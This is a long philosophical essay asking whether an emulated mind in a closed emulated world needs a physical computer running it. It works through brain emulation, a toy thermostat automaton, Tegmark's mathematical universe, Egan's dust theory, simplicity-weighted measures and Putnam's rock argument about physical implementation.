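# Whether an emulated mind in an emulated world needs a physical computer

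## What is the problem, and what do emulation and instantiation mean?

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role, not its material, makes it the state it is. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is caused by bodily damage and causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. In people, nerve cells play that role. If something else played it, there would still be pain, and many functionalists conclude that a computer could replace a brain without the person ceasing to think or feel.

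Some writers go further and suggest that a computer might simulate the brain's surroundings too. A starting state and a rule that leads from each state to the next would then describe the whole system, without mentioning anything outside it. These determine everything that follows, much as the definition of π determines its thousandth digit whether or not anyone calculates it. On this view, no machine would have to run the computation, and a mind and its world could exist as mathematics alone. Whether functionalism implies this is a question for the philosophy of mind and the theory of computation, and it is hard to answer partly because the disputants use "simulation", "computation" and "physical" in several senses.

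### From a computed brain to a computed kitchen

Suppose a woman is peeling an orange in her kitchen, and engineers replace her brain with a computation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the technique, which is to scan the brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The model would before long need a body, and something for the body to act on, because people deprived of sensation or movement in experiments seem to develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days.

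Sandberg and Bostrom describe two ways of supplying these. In the first, the brain model controls a hardware body, and the computer can be in another building. Cameras pick up light from a real orange, a translation module converts their output into the signals an optic nerve would have carried, and motor signals travel back to the hands. In the second, the engineers write a body simulator and an environment simulator. The environment simulator keeps a model of the kitchen, calculates what the thumb does to the peel, and sends back the sight and smell. Sandberg and Bostrom expect outsiders to reach the emulated person through the simulated environment. For this puzzle, suppose the engineers also close that channel and run the program with no input.

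If the signals are the same, the woman notices no change. But when she had the hardware body, her thoughts about the orange were connected to a physical orange. In the closed version, the computer is the only physical thing left. One can then ask whether her mind needs even the computer, or whether the computer only lets other people see the result.

The short fable *a simulacrum of revenge* illustrates the same discomfort. A djinn who wants a human to suffer imagines the human as a computation, then as a classical physical system that carries out the computation, then as a quantum system, then as an equivalent quantum calculation, each more faithful than the last. At the end it has only abstract mathematics that nobody has computed, and the mathematics does not seem to be suffering. Imagining slightly different mathematics would, absurdly, have created a very happy human. The djinn cannot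 tell at which step the imagined human stopped being real.

### A room with eight states

Nobody can check claims of this kind against a brain, so a system small enough to write out in full is useful. One such system is a room whose temperature $T$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with a controller $h$ that is either 1 (heating) or 0 (not heating). The temperature rises by one if $h$ is 1 and falls by one if $h$ is 0, except that it cannot go above 3 or below 0. The next $h$ is 1 if the present $T$ is 0 or 1, and 0 otherwise. Both update at the same time, so the new temperature depends on the old controller setting, and the new setting depends on the old temperature.

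| Present (T, h) | Next (T, h) | On the run from (1,1)? |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (2,1) | yes |
| (2,1) | (3,0) | yes |
| (3,0) | (2,0) | yes |
| (2,0) | (1,0) | yes |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | yes |
| (0,1) | (1,1) | yes |
| (3,1) | (3,0) | never |
| (0,0) | (0,1) | never |

From (1,1), the system cycles through six states forever. The rules also specify what would happen in the other two states, but the run never reaches them. Nobody thinks this room has a mind, but it is a useful example because most of the vocabulary of the dispute already applies to it.

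A *simulation* is a computation whose states are supposed to track the states of another system, the target, to some accuracy. For example, a wheel with six positions, marked 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, that turns one notch at a time simulates the room, because it gives the right temperatures indefinitely. An *emulation* is a simulation that reproduces every state and transition of the target at a stated level of description. The wheel is not an emulation, because none of its positions represents a room at temperature 3 with the heating on.

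Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction more formally. Let a system have a state $x$, inputs $I$ and outputs $O$, with

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

A second system simulates the first if the same inputs, from nearly the same starting state, give nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, its update rule is also $f$ after a one-to-one relabelling of states. They concede that a brain probably can't be emulated in this strict sense, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the outputs diverge. They settle for a model whose error is smaller than the brain's own noise. A brain emulated in this looser sense follows a course the original might have taken, but not necessarily the one it would have taken.

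The "stated level of description" also matters. An emulator of an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and what the processor does with them, but not the electronics. The corresponding level for a brain is much harder to identify. Functionalists often refer to an appropriate level of substitution, at which a functionally correct digital replacement would leave experience unchanged, without saying which level that is.

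The *interface* is the set of signals that pass between a brain, or its emulation, and its environment. It includes sensory signals in and motor signals out, and in Sandberg and Bostrom's design also some facts about the body, such as glucose levels. The toy controller's interface consists of its input $T$ and its output $h$. The controller and room together have no input, so closing the emulation formally removes $I$ from the equation. The controller and room still exchange $T$ and $h$, but now within the system that the equation describes.

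The *host* is the physical system that carries out an emulation. A laptop could host the room, and so could a child who moves two pegs on a board according to the table. No part of the laptop has to get warm when $T$ reaches 3. *Physical instantiation*, or implementation, is the relation between such a physical process and the abstract computation it carries out. Three wires could instantiate the room's computation, with two encoding the temperature and one the controller, provided that their voltages change from pattern to pattern as the table requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) notes that the mathematical theory of computation deals with Turing machines and algorithms in the abstract and does not explain what makes a physical system implement one. Philosophers have to supply that explanation, and their accounts differ a good deal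 in strictness. A thing does not compute merely because a computer can model it, so a laptop running a program that tracks a river is a host, but the program does not make the river a computer.

*Uninstantiated mathematics* is a mathematical structure considered apart from any physical process that carries it out, whether on the laptop, the pegs or the wires. The run from (1,1) would return to (1,1) after six steps even if nobody had ever written the table down. Platonists say that programs and Turing machines are abstract objects, while anti-Platonists treat the same formalisms as mere descriptions. Both can accept the six-step result, but the claim that a mind might exist as mathematics presupposes that there is a mathematical object that could be a mind, and an anti-Platonist has no reason to grant that.

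### Computationalism and supervenience

*Computationalism* is the form of functionalism on which carrying out the right computation suffices for a mind. It is a stronger claim than functionalism. A heater is also what it is because of its role, but a program that computes that role produces no heat. Computationalists think minds differ from heaters in this respect. Their view has consequences that sound odd. Terren Suydam pointed out on the Everything List, an email discussion group, that an array of mechanical switches with ping-pong balls rolling through it can serve as a general-purpose computer, and that a program sufficient for a mind would be sufficient there too, though it would run absurdly slowly. Stathis Papaioannou answered that this is no stranger than a mind made from little bags of water, meaning cells.

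Mind *supervenes* on matter if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Call the toy room warm when $T$ is 2 or 3. Warmth then supervenes on temperature, because the room cannot stop being warm while $T$ stays the same. The room can, however, change from one of these temperatures to the other and stay warm. Supervenience therefore does not mean that consciousness needs one particular arrangement of the material. Russell Standish complained that people often take it to mean this, in the same thread in which Suydam and Papaioannou were writing. In *The MGA revisited*, LizR (2015) pointed out that the possibility of both silicon and carbon supporting a mind shows only that no single material is necessary. It does not follow that a mind could exist without any material.

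### What the Church-Turing thesis does and does not say

Suydam reached the ping-pong mind "by Church-Turing", a thesis often invoked in these arguments. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing advanced it independently in the 1930s. It holds that a Turing machine, Turing's idealised device with a tape and a finite table of instructions, can calculate whatever an effective method can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for an effective method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions; it yields the result in finitely many steps if carried out without error; a human being could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil; and it requires no insight or ingenuity. Examples include testing a formula of propositional logic by writing out its truth table and following the toy room from state to state. Turing also showed that a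 single universal machine can compute whatever any other Turing machine can, once it has a description of that machine on its tape, which is why the same program can run on a laptop or on ping-pong balls.

The Church-Turing thesis is about what a patient clerk can work out. The claim that every physical system behaves in a way a Turing machine could compute is a separate one, called the physical Church-Turing thesis, and Sandberg and Bostrom base the idea of brain emulation on it. The claim that thinking is computing is further still from the original thesis. Even specialists confuse these claims. In the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher describes finding, in his own entry on artificial intelligence in a new encyclopedia, the statement that if Turing's thesis is correct, then stored-program computers can reproduce mental processes. Jack Copeland calls this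 inference the Church-Turing fallacy. None of these claims bears on whether a computation needs a host.

### Where the argument took place

Philosophers have discussed parts of the puzzle since the 1960s, when Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system is a Turing machine if a machine table correctly describes it. *Are We Sims?* (Beisbart 2014) comes closer to the kitchen case. It examines Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. That argument assumes that the right computational structure can give rise to consciousness in silicon as well as in neurons. Beisbart points out that such simulations have to imitate people's environments as well as their brains, and he doubts that hardware becomes conscious merely because it simulates a brain.

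The most persistent advocate of the bolder conclusion was Marchal (2008), who set out his movie graph argument on the Everything List. He uses it to try to show that computationalism is incompatible with the supervenience of experience on physical activity. Tim Maudlin had published a similar argument in academic philosophy, and Marchal described the differences between the two as slight in the thread *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*. The emulated environment came up on the list when Brent Meeker objected that consciousness must be consciousness of something, and LizR replied that one could simulate the something as well. LizR had begun by admitting to finding Marchal's argument hard to follow. On LessWrong, a discussion forum, *time panpsychism and substrate independence* discusses whether it matters if anyone runs a simulated brain. A commenter objected that going from a physical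 embodiment to a simulation already loses the physics. These posts are worth reading for their arguments, but none was peer reviewed and they have no further authority.

### Three questions that people run together

One question about the emulated woman is whether a physical process is going on. If her program is running on a server, there is one, since the machine draws current and gives off heat. If the engineers print out every state of the run and store the paper, there is still a physical object, but the computing has finished. If nobody ever writes the program, there is no physical object or process.

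Whether her mind exists because of that process is a separate question. Papaioannou and Marchal could agree about every voltage in the server and still disagree about this. Standard computationalism, as Papaioannou puts it, requires a physical computer. Marchal keeps computationalism but gives up the claim that the physical activity gives rise to the experience. Pointing to the server therefore doesn't refute him. For the reason LizR gave, the fact that the woman could have run on a different server doesn't support him either.

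Another question is whether the woman's world, including her orange, is real. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *Kant Meets Cyberpunk*, imagines that we are artificial intelligences in a virtual reality on a giant computer. He argues that computation does not require spatial properties, so space might be only the way things have to appear to us. This casts doubt on the character of the world the inhabitants think they live in, but they depend on their computer throughout. One could also hold that the woman's mind depends entirely on the server and that her orange is a real orange made of different stuff.

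The case for minds without machines is most persuasive when these questions are confused. The point that nothing in the description refers to the outside world concerns the kitchen, and perhaps what the woman can think of, whereas the claim that no machine needs to run concerns what her mind depends on. Closing the emulation removed an input but not the server, so anyone who argues that the server is also unnecessary needs a further premise.

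## Why would anyone think a simulation need not be run?

Writers who think that the server is unnecessary rarely start by denying that it matters. They usually get there through smaller claims that a computationalist finds hard to refuse. Applied to the woman in her emulated kitchen, the argument goes:

1. The speed of the computer, pauses in the run, the hardware and the encoding of the data make no difference to anything that happens in the kitchen.
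2. An algorithm that reaches the same later states without working through all the earlier ones makes no difference either.
3. The rules and the starting state already fix every later state, whether or not anyone computes it.
4. So running the program adds nothing to what happens in the kitchen.
5. So the woman has her experiences whether or not anyone runs it.

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) defends the first step. He imagines a person who survives as a program inside a simulated world, on a computer that gives outsiders no hint of the life inside it. The person could work out the laws of that world by experiment, but not what kind of computer runs it, or even that there is one. The machine could run slowly, intermittently or backwards, store its data as charges on chips or marks on a tape, and do arithmetic in Roman numerals without the person noticing.

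If a child moving the toy room's pegs from (2,1) to (3,0) stops for lunch in between, the room's states are the same as they would have been without the break. The woman's memories and her kitchen clock are also part of the emulated state, so pausing the emulation for a year leaves no trace in either. This shows only that the states are the same with or without the pause. If computationalism is true, the experiences are the same too.

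### Skipping ahead

The second step comes from Regehr's blog post *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run*, which begins with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler routinely combines some calculations and omits others. Regehr argues that a simulated person could not notice these changes, since a correct compiler preserves the program's meaning. He adds that somebody has to define what counts as preserving that meaning, typically in terms of behaviour visible from outside, such as what the program sends to a device.

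By that definition, a compiler could delete the entire kitchen and still be correct, because a closed emulation that reports nothing has no outside behaviour. So showing that an optimisation is correct in the engineer's sense doesn't establish whether it leaves the woman's experience unchanged. Regehr lists, without accepting it, the possibility that we lack programming languages that treat self-awareness as an effect the compiler must not remove.

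His harder case, which he credits to Moravec's book *Mind Children*, is an algorithm called Hashlife. It runs Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some pattern in Life can carry out any computation, so if a computer can host a mind, Life can too. Because nothing in the grid affects anything more than one cell away in a single step, an 8-by-8 block determines the state of its central 4-by-4 block two steps later, whatever surrounds the larger block. Hashlife works out that result once, stores it, and looks it up when the same block appears again. It builds large blocks from small ones, so the stored results cover more and more steps, and after a slow start the program speeds up sharply. Some regions of the grid get far ahead of others, and the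 machine skips whole stretches of local history instead of computing them step by step.

Regehr goes further and considers a simulated universe that provably winds down to a dead final state. A programmer could replace the first state with the last in a single step. He thinks this differs from Hashlife only in degree, so either Hashlife is not a way to simulate self-aware beings, or perhaps setting up the initial state is enough.

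The difference seems larger than that. Hashlife looks up a block only if it has already worked out an identical one. It works out a new block from smaller pieces, down to the level where it applies the rule cell by cell. A new thought presumably involves patterns that are not in the table, which the algorithm has to compute. The novelist Egan, in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers of his novel *Permutation City*, doubts that Hashlife would help much in simulating a human body, because patterns that perform complex computations are unlikely to benefit. *Dust*, a web page critical of the same novel, also doubts that anyone could calculate a later brain state, memories included, without calculating the states that produced the memories. The jump to heat death avoids this objection only because the final state contains nobody's memories.

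Shortcuts do exist for simple systems. The toy room returns to (1,1) every six steps, so a single division shows that it is at (2,1) after 6,000,001 steps. A host that does the division gets the right state without taking the room through those million cycles. If minds depend on the process, the second step of the argument fails for shortcuts like this.

The view that a simulation must be run also has awkward results. Regehr describes Time Warp, a method of parallel simulation in which one processor runs ahead of its neighbours and rolls back if it receives a message it should already have handled. A simulated person might suffer the same injury twice, or die and then return to life, and the final state would contain no sign of the cancelled episode. If running a program creates experience, the pain in that episode was real. Regehr finds such questions so strange that he is suspicious of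 the whole idea of simulating self-aware beings. He considers six ways out and prefers one he takes from the physicist Max Tegmark, which holds that the simulated worlds exist whether or not anyone simulates them, and that a simulation only gives us a view of them.

### A universe on a memory stick

Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, starts from the assumption that a physical reality exists independently of humans. He argues that a complete description of it would have to make sense to an alien or a computer that shared none of our concepts, so it could not use words such as "particle", which we understand partly through human experience. Tegmark calls such words baggage. Without them, the description contains only abstract entities and the relations between them, which he calls a mathematical structure.

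One of his examples has just two elements, with

$$0+0=0,\quad 0+1=1,\quad 1+0=1,\quad 1+1=0.$$

Even and odd numbers behave under addition like 0 and 1 in a system where 1 + 1 = 0, since odd plus odd makes even. A one-to-one correspondence that preserves all the relations is called an isomorphism, and Tegmark treats isomorphic structures as one structure with different labels. He concludes that if the physical world is isomorphic to a mathematical structure, it is that structure. He sees no good reason why this structure should exist physically when others do not, so he proposes that all of them do, and that mathematical and physical existence are the same thing.

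Tegmark first objects to equating the computer's steps with the moments of the simulated world. Physics lets us treat a world's whole history as one four-dimensional object, which a computer could store without calculating anything. The data would compress well, since the laws and an initial state are enough to recover the rest, and he thinks the complete description would probably fit on a memory stick. No processor is involved at that point, and it seems absurd to him that the reality of the universe described should depend on whether the stick exists.

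Computationalists, who tie experience to computing, can agree that a stick in a drawer doesn't make a universe real, since it isn't computing anything. To extend the point to the server, Tegmark has to claim that the server's only role was to specify the history, which his opponents deny. He argues that if our own universe is a four-dimensional object that simply *is*, then the woman's original brain was never a process in any deeper sense than a stored record is. The natural reply is that each state of the brain produces the next, while the states stored on the stick produce nothing. The strength of this reply depends on what causation is.

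### Clocks, dust and night shifts

Moravec reaches a similar view by arguing that a process simulates something if someone could decode it that way. Because a decoding that is impractical today may be practical tomorrow, he allows every mathematically possible one, including a huge table that assigns a scene to each state of the process. With such a table, a ticking clock simulates any world you like. But the clock is then unnecessary, since a reader could go through the table at any pace without it. Moravec asks in what sense the simulated world exists if the core of a simulation can shrink to nothing in this way. He gives a Platonist answer, that the relationships that constitute a mind exist on their own and a robot, a book or a brain is only a way of seeing them. Most of this argument depends on counting arbitrary tables as decodings, which is disputed. Anyone who denies that a clock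 and a table can simulate a world can reject the argument before it reaches its Platonist conclusion.

Egan's dust theory still requires some physical material, but hardly any organisation. In *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham runs an emulation of himself, called a Copy, and computes its states out of order, but the Copy notices nothing. Durham concludes that it doesn't matter when or where the states occur, so events scattered across the universe like dust already contain every possible Copy, without any computer to link them. Egan concedes that the experiment proves nothing, because the Copy's initial state determined what it would remember afterwards. Some readers objected that conscious states have to cause one another. Egan answers that, in the theory, causality is just correlations between states.

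Functionalists should be wary of that answer, since they define mental states by their causal roles. If causation is more than correlation, the dust contains states that resemble the woman's but nothing that plays their causal roles. *Dust* instead objects that, taken to the limit, the theory would need only a single 0, a single 1, and a rule for visiting them in the right order. All the information supposed to be in the sequence of states would then be in the rule, and the theory does not explain where the rule comes from.

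O'Brien's blog post *Rescuing Computationalism with Platonism* (2016) argues that computationalism needs abstract objects because physical ones are not enough. It uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by carrying out a program by hand. Suppose that the program suffices for a mind, and that the man goes home for the night. If the mind is suspended, a program that someone has written down but never started seems to be suspended too. If the mind has stopped existing, it is unclear why it doesn't also stop existing whenever the man pauses to pick up his pen.

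It is also hard to say how many minds a computation produces. If a partner repeats every calculation as a check, there might be one mind or two. If the partner works a thousand years later, a single mind spread over a millennium seems odd, but O'Brien finds no clear point at which one mind becomes two. He concludes that nothing settles whether, when or how often a computation occurs, so minds can't depend on computations occurring. In his view, consciousness belongs to the algorithm together with an environment, because the same mind with different inputs would have a different life.

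Vague boundaries are weak evidence that a simulation need not be run. Nobody can say in which second a person falls asleep, but people still fall asleep because of what happens in their brains. A commenter on the post, Mike, pointed out that Platonism has the same problem, because every variation on a person exists as mathematics and nothing marks where the variations stop being that person. Someone convinced by the Chinese Room cases could also reject computationalism, as Searle did. O'Brien doesn't, because he thinks we would have to regard a machine as conscious if it were as capable as we are, particularly if its makers had modelled it on the brain. That is a reason to accept computationalism, but not to think that a mind can exist without anything computing it.

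### From any run to no run

The first two steps of the argument compare a fast run with a slow one, chips with pegs, and the plain algorithm with Hashlife. At best they show that any two runs give the woman the same experiences. One of Regehr's readers went further and said that it makes no difference whether you run a closed simulation zero times, once or N times. Every earlier comparison assumed that something was running, so going from once to zero is a different kind of step, even though it looks similar.

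The third step is true, but it supports the fourth only on one reading of "what happens in the kitchen." The phrase can mean the content of the history, which a complete list of states would include, such as that she pulls at the peel and then smells it. Running the program can't change that content. The phrase can also mean events that actually occur, and whether running the program adds any of those is the point in dispute. The conclusion needs this second meaning, but the earlier steps establish only the first. Kant made a similar distinction in the *Critique of Pure Reason* when he wrote that a hundred real thalers contain no more than a hundred possible ones, but make a difference to his finances.

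A further premise could complete the argument. The premise that all mathematical structures exist is not enough by itself, because ordinary Platonists believe that every program exists without supposing that anything happens in it. To conclude that the woman's program gives rise to experiences without being run, one has to add that mathematical objects exist in the same way as physical objects such as kitchens, as Tegmark holds, or that algorithms are themselves conscious, as O'Brien holds.

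The other candidate does not require abstract objects. On this view, existing adds nothing to a complete description, so once the description includes a woman smelling an orange, no fact is missing.

### Unicorns and the Secret Fire

Scott Alexander's *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* (2025) set off a long argument among bloggers about these premises. He was arguing against theism, but his case depended on the claim that if some version of Life contains a conscious being, that being has its experiences even if nobody ever builds the computer. A commenter called Xpym objected that mathematical objects are necessary only in a game whose axioms we accept by fiat, and that their existence outside our minds is very much disputed. Alexander calls this a strong attack in his follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*,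 and tries to sidestep it. In Tolkien's creation story, God gives a merely possible world a Secret Fire that makes it exist. Alexander thinks there is no such fire. We can say with confidence that unicorns have one horn, even though they don't exist. He suggests that we can say in the same way that the people in a certain possible world are conscious, and that we are those people.

The unicorn example doesn't help his argument much. "Unicorns have one horn" describes what an animal would need to be a unicorn, but it doesn't make any animal have one. "The people in this description are conscious" might be true in the same way, without anybody feeling anything.

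A better argument for the view that a simulation need not be run is that the woman in the unrun program, as completely described, insists that she is real and gives all the reasons we would give. If those reasons are no good in her case, it is hard to see what makes them good in ours. Someone who thinks a physical computer is necessary has to reply that she isn't mistaken, because there is nobody to hold the belief, only a description of someone holding it. This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who already doubts that describing a belief differs from holding one.

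Tegmark's main argument for the premise is its economy. It removes the question of why these equations, and not others, describe something real. It also needs no extra ingredient to distinguish a physical world from an identical mathematical one. He says such an ingredient would have no observable effects. His argument from isomorphism is less convincing. A light switch has the same structure as his two-element example, since flipping it twice is the same as leaving it alone, but adding 1 and 1 doesn't light a room. Tegmark could answer that a full description of the switch would be a much richer structure that included the wiring and the light. But we could still ask whether that structure lights anything, so this answer doesn't resolve the objection.

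Other critics object on grounds of evidence or experience. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, quotes his own earlier verdict that the hypothesis is "devoid of content". Tegmark says that it predicts the discovery of further mathematical regularities in nature, but so does the more modest view that nature obeys mathematical laws. *Several Arguments Against the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis*, a reply to Alexander, begins from our experience of time, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which nothing changes. Tegmark anticipated this objection. He describes an observer as a tube through spacetime, who perceives the string of perceptions along the tube as the passage of time. This explains why she would report that time passes, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks there is more to the experience than the report.

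Another of Alexander's readers, Tup99, pointed out that he had given no evidence that the hypothesis is true. Alexander replied that it only had to be possible, because a possible alternative is enough to defeat a proof. This is fair in an argument about God, but someone who claims that an emulated mind can exist without a physical computer needs the hypothesis to be true.

The premise makes the woman's original neurons unnecessary for the same reason it makes the server unnecessary. One of Regehr's commenters compared it to punching someone, asking whether it hurt, and being told that the multiverse contains every punch that hurts. O'Brien accepts that switching off a simulated world full of people is not genocide, since the simulation was only a window onto them. He thinks murder is still wrong, at least because it cuts victims off from those who love them. Moravec goes further and argues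 that people who build simulations containing individuals in agony are not necessarily more wicked than novelists with unhappy characters, because the suffering already existed. These consequences don't refute the premise, but a functionalist who only wanted to allow for minds in silicon doesn't need to accept it.

### The objection from order

If every possible history is real, one can ask what an average inhabitant should expect to see. Smith (2000), in *Re: Permutation City*, a mailing-list message, observed that most dust worlds would be random sequences of events without physical laws, whereas the world around him looked consistent. Egan gives the same reason for not taking his own theory very seriously, although he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He says our universe obeys far simpler and more uniform laws than it would need just to contain observers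 with a lasting sense of themselves, and he reckons that arrangements with observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber lawful ones by billions to one.

"Billions" is an underestimate. Suppose the woman's view in the next instant consists of only 100 dots, each black or white. There are $2^{100}$ possible views, or about $10^{30}$, and hardly any of them look like an orange that has turned slightly in her hand. If every continuation of her history exists and all count equally, she should expect to see static. Her brain has to stay orderly for her to wonder about this, but the far side of the moon doesn't, so the fact that only orderly minds survive to wonder doesn't explain why the rest of her world stays orderly.

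The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga made a version of this objection to Alexander in terms of Boltzmann brains, which are brains that assemble by chance out of disordered particles and mostly have jumbled experiences. He argued that, across all possible universes, they would vastly outnumber observers like us. Alexander replied that if a universe like ours produces one such brain every $10^{500}$ years, and is $10^{10}$ years old, the chance of even one so far is 1 in $10^{490}$. If each inhabited universe has $10^{10}$ ordinary observers, it takes $10^{500}$ universes to produce that many chance brains. He says the most-cited estimate of how finely tuned the universe is is only 1 in $10^{229}$, so ordinary observers would still far outnumber chance brains.

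He admits that both numbers are "extremely made up". They also cover only universes with matter and laws roughly like ours. The collection of all structures includes much worse cases, such as the worlds the blogger Bentham's Bulldog mentions, which match ours up to the next second and then turn to jello. Tegmark warns that not everything we can imagine is a well-defined structure, but such a world seems to be one, because its history follows the usual laws up to a certain time and an arbitrary table of data after that.

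### Counting short programs for more

The usual reply is that structures don't all count equally. Each one is represented by a computer program in a prefix-free code, where no program is the beginning of another. A program of $n$ bits gets the weight $2^{-n}$. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free code, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. The weights in a prefix-free code never add up to more than 1, even if there are infinitely many programs. Each weight is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit. A structure whose program is 20 bits longer therefore counts $2^{20}$, or about a million, times less.

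Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, explains where the idea comes from. Ray Solomonoff defined the probability of some data as the chance that a simple universal computer would output them when given a random program. A theorem by Leonid Levin lets us estimate this probability as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

It is tempting to say that every chaotic world takes a long program and can therefore be ignored. But there are a great many chaotic worlds. Let the program for the lawful kitchen have $L$ bits. A program that follows the same laws up to some moment and then copies out $n$ arbitrary bits needs about $L+s+n$ bits, where $s$ covers the instruction to switch, the time of the switch and the number of bits to copy. There are $2^n$ ways to choose the arbitrary bits, so together these programs weigh

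$$2^n \times 2^{-(L+s+n)} = 2^{-(L+s)}.$$

The $n$ has cancelled out, so only $s$, the number of bits needed to state the exception, protects the woman against chaos. If $s$ is 20, all the disorderly continuations of that kind together weigh about a millionth as much as the orderly one, which protects her well provided that the weights are the right ones.

Part of the case for unequal weights is sound. Nobody can pick a positive integer at random with every integer equally likely. Alexander quotes a proof by the Reddit user elliotglazer. Suppose you could do it, and did it twice. Whatever the first number was, almost all the others are larger, so you should be certain that the second is larger. If you had looked at the second number first, you would have been just as certain that the first was larger.

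Bentham's Bulldog's main objection is that Tegmark's multiverse destroys induction. If there are infinitely many deceived people and infinitely many undeceived ones, the two groups can be paired off one to one, so neither is larger, even if each galaxy contains ten billion undeceived people and a single deceived one. He calls giving simple worlds more weight an epicycle. Alexander replies that this way of counting would make your chance of being the richest person in the world one in two, and likewise for the tallest and the ugliest. Holding none of ten such titles would then be a coincidence of about 1 in 1,000. Bentham's Bulldog believes in infinitely many universes himself, so he needs unequal weights as much as Tegmark does.

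It doesn't follow that the weights should favour simplicity. A commenter called EigenCat asked why they should favour it over any other criterion. A partial answer is that there are only finitely many programs below any given length, so under any scheme, weights that add up to 1 have to become small for very long programs. But a scheme could do this and still give nine tenths of the total weight to one chaotic world.

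Alexander also appeals to Occam's razor. We face infinitely many hypotheses about why there is a pen on the desk, and we handle them by giving most of our belief to the simple ones. But only one of those hypotheses is true, and the weights measure our confidence in each. In Tegmark's multiverse every world is real, so the weights have to measure something about the worlds themselves, such as how much experience they contain, and we can't learn that from good habits of reasoning.

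The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and Alexander calls this dependence the only hole in the theory. He imagines a perverse language in which the single bit 1 stands for the whole Harry Potter universe, so that most observers should expect to live there. Switching languages changes the length of a program by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator, but a translator of 1,000 bits could still change the relative weight of two worlds by a factor of up to $2^{1000}$. One could penalise the perverse language because its compiler is complicated, but measuring the compiler requires another language, and Tegmark's multiverse has no underlying machine to determine which language to use. Tegmark describes the choice of a measure as an unsolved problem.

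Leuenberger's own use of the weights creates a different difficulty, because it makes the hardware matter again. He imagines a philosopher who cannot tell whether he is the original in a room or an emulation in an emulated room. If he leaves by the red door, the original receives a large reward, but the emulation dies a torturous death. If he leaves by the blue door, the original receives nothing and the emulation ends painlessly. To decide, the philosopher compares the shortest programs that would generate his experience in each case. Such a program has to compute the history of the universe, find his mind in it, extract the mind's computation from the physical events, and derive the experience from that computation. Extracting the emulation's computation needs a longer program, which must interpret currents in chips as numbers, and the numbers as neurons, through many layers of software.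 A difference of 20 bits would make him a million times more likely to be the original. He expects the difference to be much greater, so he chooses the red door.

Leuenberger also treats these weights as quantities of consciousness, and concludes that a realistic digital emulation would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the brain it copies. Few functionalists will accept that, and the figures again depend on the choice of language. But the result is awkward for anyone who combines the weights with the first step of the argument, according to which hardware and encoding make no difference to the person inside. If length also weights the ways of finding a mind within a physical universe, hardware and encoding affect how much that person's experience counts. Tegmark asks whether a simulation exists "more" if someone also runs it on a computer, and under this weighting the answer could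 be yes.

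## What makes a physical process count as running this brain and this world?

Moravec's claim that a ticking clock can simulate any world depended on accepting an arbitrary table as a decoding. If we accept such tables, the clock on the wall above the woman's server runs her kitchen as much as the server does. To avoid that conclusion, we need a criterion for which pairings between physical states and computational states are good enough. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly without considering emulated worlds, but the problem is worst for a closed emulation.

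### The clock on the wall

According to the *simple mapping account*, a physical system runs a computation if there is a mapping $f$ from physical states to computational states such that, whenever the system goes from $p$ to $q$, the computation's rule leads from $f(p)$ to $f(q)$. Any such mapping counts, however odd. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, defends this account because it adds nothing to the mathematical theory of computation.

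A digital clock that also shows the date never repeats a reading. Suppose 12:00 stands for the toy room's state (1,1), 12:01 for (2,1), 12:02 for (3,0), 12:03 for (2,0), 12:04 for (1,0) and 12:05 for (0,1). The room should then return to (1,1), so 12:06 also stands for that state, and the pairing continues in the same way all day. The clock now matches the room's run step for step, so on the mapping account it runs the room, and like the laptop, it needn't heat up to do so.

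Hilary Putnam turned this trick into a theorem about finite-state automata in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). A finite-state automaton, such as the toy room, is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule that leads from each state to the next. Putnam claimed that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, runs every finite-state automaton that has no inputs.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof. Light and gravity from outside keep reaching the rock, so its complete physical state never repeats. The proof divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals, and no state occurs in more than one interval. It then defines "being in (1,1)" as being in any of the states from the first interval or the seventh, "being in (2,1)" as being in any of those from the second, and so on. Under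 these definitions, the rock obeys the room's table for seven minutes.

The argument also applies to the woman and her kitchen. They have far more states than the room, but a run is still a sequence of states, and an hour of it needs only one interval for each step.

### Why the closed emulation is the worst case

While the woman still had a hardware body, her surroundings limited what could count as her brain, because the emulation had to move real arms in response to a real orange. Shagrir notes in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that a rock can't run an automaton whose inputs and outputs have to be particular physical organs, because it has no such organs. This weakens Putnam's result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system with given physical inputs and outputs would run only the automata that produce those outputs from those inputs, although infinitely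 many automata still do.

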